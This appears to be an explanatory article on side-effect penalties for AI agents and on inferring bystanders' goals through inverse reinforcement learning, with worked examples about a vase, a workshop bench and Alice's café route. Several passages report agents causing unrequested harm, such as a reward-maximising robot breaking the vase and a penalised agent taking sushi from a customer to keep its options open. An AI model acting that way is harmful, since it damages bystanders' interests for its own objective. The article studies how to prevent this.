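# Learning which goals bystanders are likely to have, for use in side-effect penalties

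## Side-effect penalties and the goals they protect

A side-effect penalty is a term that a designer adds to an AI agent's objective to lower the agent's score when its work makes other possible goals harder to reach. The agent can be any AI system or robot. It carries out a task for a user, often in a place it shares with bystanders, who are people or other agents it does not serve but can affect. A side effect is a change to that place that the task did not require. To compute the penalty, the designer needs a set of goals to protect and a weight for each. The first penalties weighted all goals equally or drew them at random. Later researchers have tried to learn the weights from evidence about what people want.

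Side effects matter to bystanders because people now use personal AI agents in spaces they share with others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one user while a bystander is present. It measures the bystander's empowerment, which is how much someone's actions influence what happens next. An observer can compute empowerment without knowing the person's goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), and the assistant's objective and capability strongly affected the result. Most earlier research on side effects considered only the user.

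### A robot, a room and a vase

Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands in its direct path. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action, such as a step to the left, leads from one state to the next. The designer supplies a reward function, which scores states. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards, so the robot has a reason to hurry. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward someone can expect from state s onwards.

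Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the far side and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. The straight path takes five steps and breaks the vase, and is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The detour around the vase takes seven steps and is worth 0.99⁷, or about 0.932. The reward function doesn't include the vase, so breaking it carries no penalty, and a robot working as designed to maximise reward takes the straight path.

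*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the general form of this failure. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty on changing the environment. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

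Simple versions of that idea have problems. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state will resist changes that other people make. A penalty on irreversible actions fails when the task requires one. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and breaking the first egg incurs the full penalty, so the agent receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

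### The future-task formula

A group at DeepMind took a different starting point. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. They added to the agent's task reward an amount that depends on how well it could still carry out such later tasks:

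β · Σ P(g) · V_g(s)

Here g is a possible goal, and Σ sums the terms over all goals. P(g) is the goal prior, the probability that g turns out to be the goal somebody wants. V_g(s) is the value function for g, starting from s, the state the agent leaves behind. The penalty weight β sets how much this sum counts relative to the current task. The formula is written as a reward but works as a penalty, because an action that puts a goal out of reach lowers V_g(s) and therefore the agent's total.

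Each goal is a state of the environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 before. If the agent needs N steps to get there, V_g(s) is γ^N. At γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and an unreachable goal is worth 0. Under the full formula, the agent receives the whole amount when its task ends and a fraction 1−γ of it at each earlier step, as if the current task might stop at any moment and the next one begin. To set β, Krakovna and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent finish its task.

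The plain formula can make an agent interfere with bystanders, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any goal that involves the dish, so the agent takes it off the belt to keep those goals open. To prevent this, the group compared the agent's state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In an environment without chance events, the agent gets credit for a goal only up to the lower of two values, one computed from its actual state and the other from the baseline. It therefore gains nothing by taking the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

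In the tests, an agent without any penalty broke the vase in every episode. With the future-task reward and the baseline, the agent never broke it and left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the values, as larger environments would require, the agent was less reliable and broke an average of 0.12 vases per episode. The test environments are tiny, and their goals represent tasks the agent might have to do later. The customer's own wishes are taken into account only through the baseline.

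### Equal weights and random goals

Krakovna and colleagues made the simplest choice for P(g) and gave every possible goal state the same probability, one divided by the number of states. An earlier penalty from the same group, relative reachability (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*), also used equal weights. It measured how much harder the agent had made each state to reach and averaged this over all states.

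Attainable utility preservation, a method from Oregon State University and UC Berkeley, replaced goal states with randomly generated reward functions. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) had the agent compare how much of each random reward it could obtain after taking an action with how much it could obtain after doing nothing. The penalty grew with the difference, whether the action raised or lowered the obtainable reward. They used thirty random functions by default, but found that five were enough. One of their gridworlds contained a pacing human, effectively a bystander, and the penalised agent avoided bumping into him without being told that collisions were bad.

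Turner and colleagues argued that random goals can work because very different goals often depend on the same things. Damage to a factory machine hinders every plan that uses the machine, including the one the designer intended, so an agent that keeps arbitrary options open will often keep the right one open too. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended this approach to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which fragile patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced after training on random exploration. Across four tasks, the penalised agent caused between 28% and roughly 75% of the side effects of an unpenalised one. They noted that the method neither assumes nor models another agent.

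This is a serious argument for leaving the goal prior unchanged, but it is weakest for harms that matter a great deal to someone and block few other plans, or no more than a trivial change would. Suppose a room contains a vase and a paper cup, each of which can break permanently. Half of all possible states contain a whole vase, and half contain a whole cup. Smashing either one makes half of the goal states unreachable, so weighting all goals equally penalizes the agent about the same for both, even though the vase's owner would care more about the vase.

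### The case for learning the weights

Amodei and colleagues had already written in 2016 that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to the interests of others, which is what people care about. They noted that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They wrote that an agent would ideally understand all the other agents around it, including humans, and make sure that its actions did not harm their interests, but they thought practical systems of that kind were still a long way off. They also sketched a more modest option, in which the agent is uncertain about the true reward and starts with a prior that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

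The designers of the penalties reached a similar view on technical grounds. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues observed that people value the reachability of some states much more than others, and proposed giving each state its own weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues suggested the same for the task distribution, P(g) in the formula. Turner and colleagues speculated that in larger settings, where the agent sees only part of its environment, a few auxiliary rewards with some relevance to the task would be enough. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets would then be penalized for interfering with any of these.

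Reviewers of the 2020 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised two objections about the choice of goals. One said that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue it was supposed to avoid, and that people constantly take the likelihood of tasks into account. Equal weights over all states cover every statue in principle, but the agents estimated the sum from only ten goals sampled from a very large set, which can easily miss the statue in the robot's way. The other reviewer asked whether an agent would ever use eggs for breakfast if it might need them later for a cake. A prior that ranks goals by likelihood helps with both problems, because it makes the sample more likely to include goals that people have and lets the agent give little weight to a cake that nobody is planning.

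Changing the penalty weight β cannot make up for a penalty that ignores which side effects are harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for output and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen, while others give off poison. The penalty favours whichever reaction produces the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic. With a high β the plant stands idle, and with a low β it may release poison, because β carries no information about which waste is harmful. The paper adds that attainable utility preservation can include such information through its choice of reward functions, but that how to specify it remains an open problem.

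Krakovna and colleagues recommended learning from people but had reservations about it. They were unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects, and they expected this to depend on how varied the situations were in which people had provided oversight. They thought that an automatically computed penalty would be more robust, and that designers could combine it with learning from people.

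### The workbench

A small calculation shows how much can depend on P(g). A robot is moving a loaded pallet through a workshop. The short route leaves the pallet in front of a workbench that a carpenter, the bystander, may want to use. A detour keeps the bench clear but reduces the robot's task reward by 2 points. The penalty weight β is 10. Blocking the bench lowers the value of the goal "work at the bench" by 1, from fully attainable to unattainable, and affects no other goal.

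The robot saves 2 points by taking the short route but loses 10 × P(bench) × 1, so it takes the detour only if P(bench) exceeds 0.2.

If the designer lists twenty goals and treats them as equally likely, P(bench) is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5, and the robot blocks the bench. If the designer has instead learned from evidence about this workshop that P(bench) is 0.6, the expected loss is 6, and the robot goes round.

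The designer could also get the detour under equal weights by raising β above 40. But the robot would then give up the same 2 points to protect any of the other nineteen goals from a similar loss, including goals that nobody in the workshop has ever had. A learned prior concentrates the protection on the likely goal. Because probabilities add up to 1, the other nineteen goals then share 0.4, about 0.02 each, and a bystander who needs one of them has less protection than under equal weights.

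The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the carpenter could push the pallet aside in a moment, the value of the goal might fall by only 0.1. The expected loss would then be 0.6 even with the learned prior, and the robot would reasonably take the short route. It therefore matters whose abilities V_g describes. In the 2020 formula, V_g describes the agent's own abilities, so a robot that can lift pallets would treat the bench as almost as accessible as before, even though a carpenter who cannot lift them would be stuck. The example therefore uses the carpenter's value function. This is in line with *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the agent's future abilities with a distribution over other agents' value functions.

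Researchers have drawn on three sources to estimate figures such as 0.6. The oldest is behaviour. Someone who has watched the carpenter walk to the bench every morning can infer a good deal about what the carpenter wants. The second is the observed state, meaning how people have left their surroundings before the agent starts work. Tools laid out on the bench are evidence of this kind, and so is an unbroken vase in a busy room, since people must have taken care to walk around it. The most recent is the language model, which is trained on text that describes much of what people do in workshops and can generate likely goals before the robot has seen the carpenter.

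## Learning goals from watched behaviour, from 2000

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Researchers developed IRL mainly to automate tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify, such as driving. The machine usually watches a demonstrator whose task it will take over, so most of the evidence concerns people in a position close to the user's. The methods do not depend on the machine serving the person it watches, so an agent could also use them to estimate what a bystander wants.

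### One behaviour, many reward functions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that a person always acts optimally and characterised all the reward functions that would make that person's policy optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every state, the person's action is worth at least as much as any alternative. Many functions qualify, including one that gives 0 in every state, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find by linear programming. This is a heuristic, since the person's real reward function may have a narrow margin.

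Degeneracy matters for a side-effect penalty even when the candidate reward functions all look sensible. Suppose the carpenter walks past a sink to the workbench every morning. One reward function gives 1 for being at the bench and 0 for being at the sink. Another gives 1 for the bench and 0.9 for the sink. An optimal carpenter goes to the bench under both, so the observed behaviour fits them equally well. If the robot's pallet blocks the bench, the carpenter loses 1 under the first function but only 0.1 under the second, because the sink is nearly as good. With the penalty weight of 10 used earlier, and 2 points to save by blocking the bench, the robot should take the detour under the first function and block the bench under the second.

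### A probability for each reward function

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued that an observer should hold a probability distribution over reward functions and update it with each observed action, instead of looking for a single answer. They illustrated why with a small environment in which a person keeps returning to a group of three states, any of which could contain the reward.

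The update needs a model of how people choose. Let Q\*(s, a, R) be the total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if R is the person's reward function. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)). Someone who chooses in this way is noisily rational: better actions are more likely, but mistakes happen. The number α expresses how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows they approach perfection. For a record O of states sᵢ and actions aᵢ, Bayes' theorem then gives

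P(R | O) = (1/Z) · exp( α Σᵢ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R) ) · P(R)

P(R) is the observer's prior probability for R, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula can supply the P(bench) that the robot needs. Suppose that the bench is the only one of the twenty equally likely goals to the left of the workshop door, that a step towards the carpenter's goal is worth 1 more than a step away from it, and that α = 1. Each time the carpenter turns left, the odds in favour of the bench grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. P(bench) rises from 0.05 to about 0.13 after one morning, 0.28 after two and 0.51 after three. The robot's threshold was 0.2, so it starts taking the detour after the second morning. If α were 0.1, P(bench) would reach only about 0.07 after three mornings.

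The prior P(R) also affects the answer. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a Laplacian prior (which favours values near zero) when few states are likely to matter, and a prior with peaks at high and low rewards when the person is pursuing a definite goal. They proved that Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, if the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal. Ng and Russell's heuristic therefore implicitly assumed that few states matter to people. In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, where the simulated demonstrators were good but imperfect, the Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were.

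Computation is the main obstacle. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, such as small ones with discrete states.

### Matching feature counts

The approach that did scale comes from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). It describes each state by its features, f(s), and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = θ · f(s). In a workshop, the features might include being at the bench and stepping in wet varnish. An observer records how often each feature occurs on an average trip, and the method looks for a policy with the same expected counts. If that assumption holds, any such policy gets the same average reward as the person did, whatever the weights are.

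Usually no perfectly optimal policy reproduces the recorded counts, while many partly random ones do. Ziebart and colleagues choose the policy with the highest causal entropy, which means the one that leaves each action as uncertain as the counts allow, given only what the person could know at that moment. They showed that this policy has the form

π(a | s) = exp( Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) ), where V_soft(s) = log Σ exp Q_soft(s, a), summed over the actions a

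Q_soft(s, a) is the present reward plus the expected V_soft of the next state. The policy is again noisily rational, but unlike in the Bayesian version, the person's future choices are also noisy, and the size of the weights θ plays the role of α.

To find θ, the algorithm starts from a guess, then computes the policy and the feature counts that policy would produce. It changes each weight in proportion to the recorded count minus the predicted one. If people step in the varnish 0.1 times per trip and the first guess predicts 2 times, the difference is −1.9, so the weight on varnish falls. The algorithm repeats this until the counts match.

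Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of five clumsy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. A controller built from the learned costs did at least as well as the recorded flights under the true costs. A margin-based method did badly, because the recorded flights' features didn't match those of an optimal flight under any cost function. They also proved that, by a standard measure, their policy has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions. That guarantee covers what the person will do in the setting the observer has modelled, but not how much the person would mind losing an option.

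Economists had arrived at almost the same equations from a different starting point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the parallel and a difference in interpretation. In many IRL models, a person's departures from the best action are mistakes or a taste for randomness. In the economists' models, the person chooses perfectly but has momentary reasons that the observer cannot see. Both interpretations can fit the same data yet suggest different penalties. If a visitor to the workshop walks to the window once, a robot using the first interpretation can treat this as a slip. Under the second, the visitor had a reason to go there, so access to the window deserves some protection.

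### From one person to a population

A posterior over the carpenter's goals helps a robot that will meet the same carpenter again. But a goal prior has to cover people the robot has never seen, so it must describe how goals are distributed across a population.

The simplest approach is to fit one reward function to everybody's pooled behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) they know of. Google researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. An average can work well for this purpose, which was to recommend routes to the system's users. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when an agent must act on someone's behalf and is unsure of the reward function, the best policy is the one that is optimal for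 the average reward function.

Averaging the reward functions can make a penalty badly wrong. Suppose half of all visitors want the bench, the other half want the sink, and each visit ends when the visitor reaches one of them. The averaged reward function gives 0.5 for either place. If the robot blocks the bench, the average visitor goes to the sink and still gets 0.5, so the penalty registers no loss. If the two goals are kept separate, the penalty counts the half of visitors who lose everything they came for. The expected loss is then 0.5, which at a penalty weight of 10 gives a penalty of 5 points, enough to justify the detour.

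Hierarchical IRL estimates a separate reward function for each person while still learning from everyone's behaviour. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) models each person's reward function as a draw from a population distribution that the observer does not know. The observer starts with a hyperprior, a probability distribution over possible populations. One of the paper's algorithms draws many candidate populations from the hyperprior. For each candidate, it draws a reward function and a degree of rationality for every person, then calculates how probable that person's recorded actions would be. Candidates that make everyone's behaviour probable receive more weight. The weighted candidates give estimates of each person's rewards and of the population.

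Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf wanted to tell demonstrators' goals apart and to interpret behavioural experiments. Their population distribution is the kind of distribution that P(g) represents in a penalty, though they did not study bystanders. Related methods, covered in Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey of IRL, sort recorded trajectories into clusters that share a reward function and infer the number of clusters from the data. These methods would suit a workshop where visitors fall into a few types that nobody has listed in advance.

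When the list of possible goals is short, an observer can estimate the probability of each one by counting. Suppose the observer has watched 50 visitors, can tell which of 10 possible goals each one had, and never saw anyone pursue the tenth. Raw frequencies give the tenth goal a probability of 0, so the penalty doesn't protect it. The usual correction is to add a small number to every count. Adding 1 gives the tenth goal a probability of 1/60, or about 0.017, while adding 0.1 gives it 0.1/51, or about 0.002.

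The added number affects how much of its own reward the robot will give up to keep the tenth goal within reach for the fifty-first visitor. At a penalty weight of 10, equal weights would make it give up as much as 1 point. Adding 1 lowers that to about 0.17 points, and adding 0.1 lowers it to about 0.02. Fifty visitors are too few to justify the lowest figure on their own. If one visitor in fifty had the tenth goal, which is close to the probability that adding 1 gives, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 50 visitors observed had it.

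A hierarchical model can learn the right correction from other places. The observer should make a larger correction if visitors to a dozen other workshops often had unusual goals, and a smaller one if visitors everywhere wanted the same few things. In practice the observer also has to infer each visitor's goal, so a visitor who probably wanted the bench might add 0.7 to the bench's count and 0.3 to another goal's. Neither refinement helps with a goal that is missing from the list of ten.

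### False beliefs and temptation

Counting destinations assumes that people end up where they want to be, apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied people who make systematic mistakes, such as a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day. A model may predict this person's behaviour very well and still infer the wrong values.

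They added two kinds of error to the noisily rational model. People in it may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means more impatience. Such a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Only some of the simulated people foresee these changes of mind.

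Evans and colleagues illustrated this with a small street map. Alice does not expect to be tempted by donuts, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop, and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but expects the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model jointly infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise from paths like these. If someone walks past a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café, one possible explanation under the model is that they wanted noodles.

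The researchers then compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the characters had accurate information and had seen them choose the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. They cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations for each path.

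The third experiment bears most directly on whether preferences can be inferred by counting choices. Fifty people saw a character go to the donut shop twice and to the café once, and 54% of them judged that the character preferred the café. The model gave that conclusion a probability of 0.59, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split, but it shows that many people do not simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. The characters were fictional, so there were no true preferences to check these judgements against. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

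They were thinking of recommendation and planning systems for users. A further reason for caution with bystanders is that they never asked for the robot's help. If a robot blocked the donut shop because it had concluded that Alice really wanted the café, it would be acting on a contestable theory about her. A goal prior can avoid this by giving weight to both places.

### Goals and irrationality

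Evans and colleagues could infer biases because they had decided in advance which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without deciding this in advance. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and bias. They also assumed that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so that any difficulty in inferring R could not come from a shortage of data.

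Armstrong and Mindermann's first result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For every reward function R, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, even if it ignores R and always behaves that way. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because the planner could ignore R there too. Many arguments of this type fail if the observer prefers simpler explanations, so they also considered that preference. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together.

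Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to the carpenter, each of them would distort a side-effect penalty in its own way:

- The carpenter wants nothing and walks to the bench by fixed habit. All value functions are then 0, and the robot may block anything.
- The carpenter wants only to perform, in every situation, exactly the action that he or she does perform. The penalty would protect the current routine and nothing that the routine is for.
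- The carpenter hates the bench and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Blocking the bench would then count as a favour.

The last of these follows a general pattern. In any sensible account of a person, one can reverse the reward function and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. Choosing the simplest account therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

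Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture with qualitative support. The whole result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, though the point about reversed goals depends on much less.

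Armstrong and Mindermann argue in their conclusion that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, because they constantly judge each other's goals and failings and often agree. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones and enough data will be sufficient to infer goals. They point to a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. Rawat and Rust describe an example in which the assumption is about the goal. Economists who studied professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, and used the servers' choices to infer what they believed, sometimes wrongly, about their chances.

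The reply seems sound for a bystander in a workshop. Few people would dispute the assumption that those who go somewhere every day usually have a use for it, and this is enough to rule out the idea that the carpenter hates the bench. It doesn't settle harder cases, such as the smoker and Alice, where reasonable observers disagree about which part of the behaviour is the mistake.

### Ambiguities that change a penalty

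Even if people are noisily rational exactly as the model assumes, their behaviour leaves several things about their reward function undetermined. Gleave and Toyer ignore two of these, rescaling the reward function and a change called potential shaping, because neither alters which policy is best. That is correct for a machine that will imitate the demonstrator, but a side-effect penalty compares the values of states, which both changes affect.

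Doubling someone's reward function doubles the loss that the penalty counts when the agent gets in their way. Behaviour gives some indication of how strong someone's preferences are, because people choose less consistently between options of similar value. With α = 5, a carpenter who values the bench 0.1 more than the sink chooses it 62% of the time, and one who values it 1 more chooses it 99% of the time. But with α = 50, the first carpenter would also choose it 99% of the time. The choices depend only on the product of α and the difference in value, so an observer can't tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. The DeepMind penalty of 2020 set the scale by convention and made every goal worth 1, so a passing whim counted as much as an urgent need.

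Potential shaping takes any function h of the state and, at each step, subtracts h(s) from the person's reward for the state they are in and adds γh(s′) for the state they reach. These terms cancel across successive steps, so the person's choices do not change, but the value of every state changes from V(s) to V(s) − h(s). Suppose the workshop is worth 1 to the carpenter with the bench clear and 0 with it blocked. If h is also 1 and 0 in those two states, the shaped value is 0 in both. The carpenter behaves as before, but a penalty based on the shaped values does not discourage blocking the bench.

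*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a formula that shows how far this freedom goes. For a noisily rational policy π and any function ν of state and time that ends at 0, the reward function

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

produces exactly that policy and has ν as its soft value function. An observer can therefore write down almost any set of values and find a reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. Without further assumptions, behaviour in one fixed environment puts practically no limit on the quantity that a side-effect penalty uses. More observations do not help. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the rival reward functions generate data with the same distribution, so no method of estimation can separate them.

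*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, only one other kind of change leaves the behaviour intact, namely altering rewards in situations the behaviour never reaches. These situations matter little for imitation, but a side effect often creates one. The record of the carpenter's mornings contains nothing about what happens when a pallet is in front of the bench, because nobody had seen that before the robot arrived.

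Further assumptions can fill these gaps, but they may be wrong. If the observer assumes that each person has a single goal state with reward 1, and that every other state has reward 0, this generally rules out shaped reward functions, and behaviour can identify the goal. But it also rules out a carpenter who would be nearly as happy at the sink, so the robot will protect the bench as if nothing could replace it. Economists often instead fix the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit all past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change.

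Watching people in different circumstances gives better evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that an observer can recover a noisily rational person's reward function, up to an added constant, by watching that person in two environments with sufficiently different rules for how actions lead to outcomes. The constant doesn't affect a penalty that compares two states in a task without end, because it changes both values equally. In the workshop, if a delivery happened to block the bench last month, we could tell whether the carpenter had a good substitute by whether they moved to the sink and carried on or spent an hour clearing the way.

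People also adapt to each other, and few results cover that case. Ziebart and colleagues tried to infer what each of three agents wanted as they chased and avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where no agent served another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a follower who responds to another player. It finds that an observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies may be unable to recover the follower's reward function, or even a substitute that predicts the follower's responses to other policies. A bystander is in a similar position to the follower when a robot enters the room, because the observer has only recorded behaviour from before the robot arrived.

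## Inferring preferences from one state of the world, 2019

A robot that arrives in a new place has usually not seen anybody act there, but it can see the place itself, which people have already arranged, used and looked after. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed using this state as evidence of what those people want. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), infers a reward function from a single state.

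The paper's main example is a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot has never watched Alice, but it knows that she has been walking around the room and that the vase is still whole. Relatively few ways of moving about the room would have left it whole, so she probably took care to avoid it. Alice is a user because she gives the robot its task, and the same is true throughout the paper's experiments. But the inference requires only that she acted in the room before the robot did, which may also be true of a bystander.

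*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a blog post about the same work, explains inference in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so it happens under few reward functions, and an intact vase is good evidence for those few. A vase gets dusty without any effort, whatever its owner wants, so dust is very little evidence about the owner's preferences.

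Amodei and colleagues rely on the same idea when they expect side effects to be bad on average. Lindner and colleagues describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of what people want from their environment. It is coarse because it also discourages changes that people would like. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot asked for coffee buys a cup because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker. A robot that knew which things people had put effort into could protect those and use the rest.

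### Chances to break the vase

An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it the more often she has crossed the room. Suppose that each time she crosses, she leaves the vase intact with probability 0.98 if she cares about it and 0.5 if she is indifferent. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she cares. If the vase is intact after one crossing, that probability rises to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.5), or 0.66. A caring Alice would leave the vase intact through five crossings with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.904, and an indifferent one with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031, so an intact vase after five crossings raises the probability that she cares to 0.97. If she never passed near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the probability stays at 0.5.

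A broken vase is evidence that Alice doesn't care about the vase, but this evidence is weaker after more crossings. It lowers the probability that she cares to 0.04 after one crossing but only to 0.09 after five, because a careful person has had more chances to break the vase by accident.

The robot seldom knows how often anyone crossed the room. Suppose it assigns equal probability to five crossings and to none. A caring Alice then leaves the vase intact with probability 0.952, the average of 1 and 0.904, and an indifferent Alice does so with probability 0.516. If the robot finds the vase intact, the probability that she cares is 0.65. This calculation averages over what might have happened before the robot arrived, and RLSP does the same for every possible past.

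### Summing over pasts

RLSP borrows its model of people from maximum causal entropy IRL, so Alice is noisily rational and her reward function is θ · f(s). Suppose she acted for T steps, from an early state s₋T to the observed state s₀. A past, written τ, is one complete sequence of states and actions between the two. Its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The symbol Π multiplies the terms for all the steps. In each step, π is the probability that Alice picks the action if her weights are θ, and the last factor is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The robot sees only s₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

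p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every past τ that ends in s₀

RLSP looks for the θ that maximizes this sum. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, had already described a more general problem, in which an observer must infer the parameters behind a person's paths from a summary of each path. In RLSP, the summary is the last state of the path.

The algorithm starts from a guess for θ and improves it step by step, using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the probability of s₀ rises fastest:

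∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The first factor, p(τ | s₀, θ), is the probability that Alice followed the path τ, given s₀ and the current guess at the weights. The second factor, ∇ ln p(τ | θ), is the correction ordinary IRL would make to the weights if the observer had watched her follow τ. RLSP therefore runs IRL on every possible past at once and gives more probable pasts more influence. The formula follows from two steps of calculus. The gradient of the logarithm of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum, and the gradient of each p(τ | θ) is p(τ | θ) times the gradient of its logarithm. Dividing p(τ | θ) by the sum, p(s₀ | θ), gives the first factor.

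For a single past, the correction is

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σₜ ( f(sₜ) + E[Fₜ₊₁(s′)] − Fₜ(sₜ) )

Fₜ(s) is the total of each feature that Alice can expect from time t until the robot arrives, if she is in state s at time t. The first two terms give the totals she can expect once she has chosen her action, and the last term gives the totals she could expect just before choosing. The weight on a feature rises if her action led to more of it than her usual behaviour would. E[ ] averages over the states that could have followed her action, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. Shah and colleagues derived this exact gradient because the approximate one from Ziebart and colleagues wasn't accurate enough for their purpose.

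With five possible actions and twenty steps, Alice could have taken about 95 trillion sequences of actions, too many to list. RLSP instead works forward one time step at a time. For each state, it stores only the probability that Alice was there and a running total of the corrections, and it computes both from the figures for the previous step.

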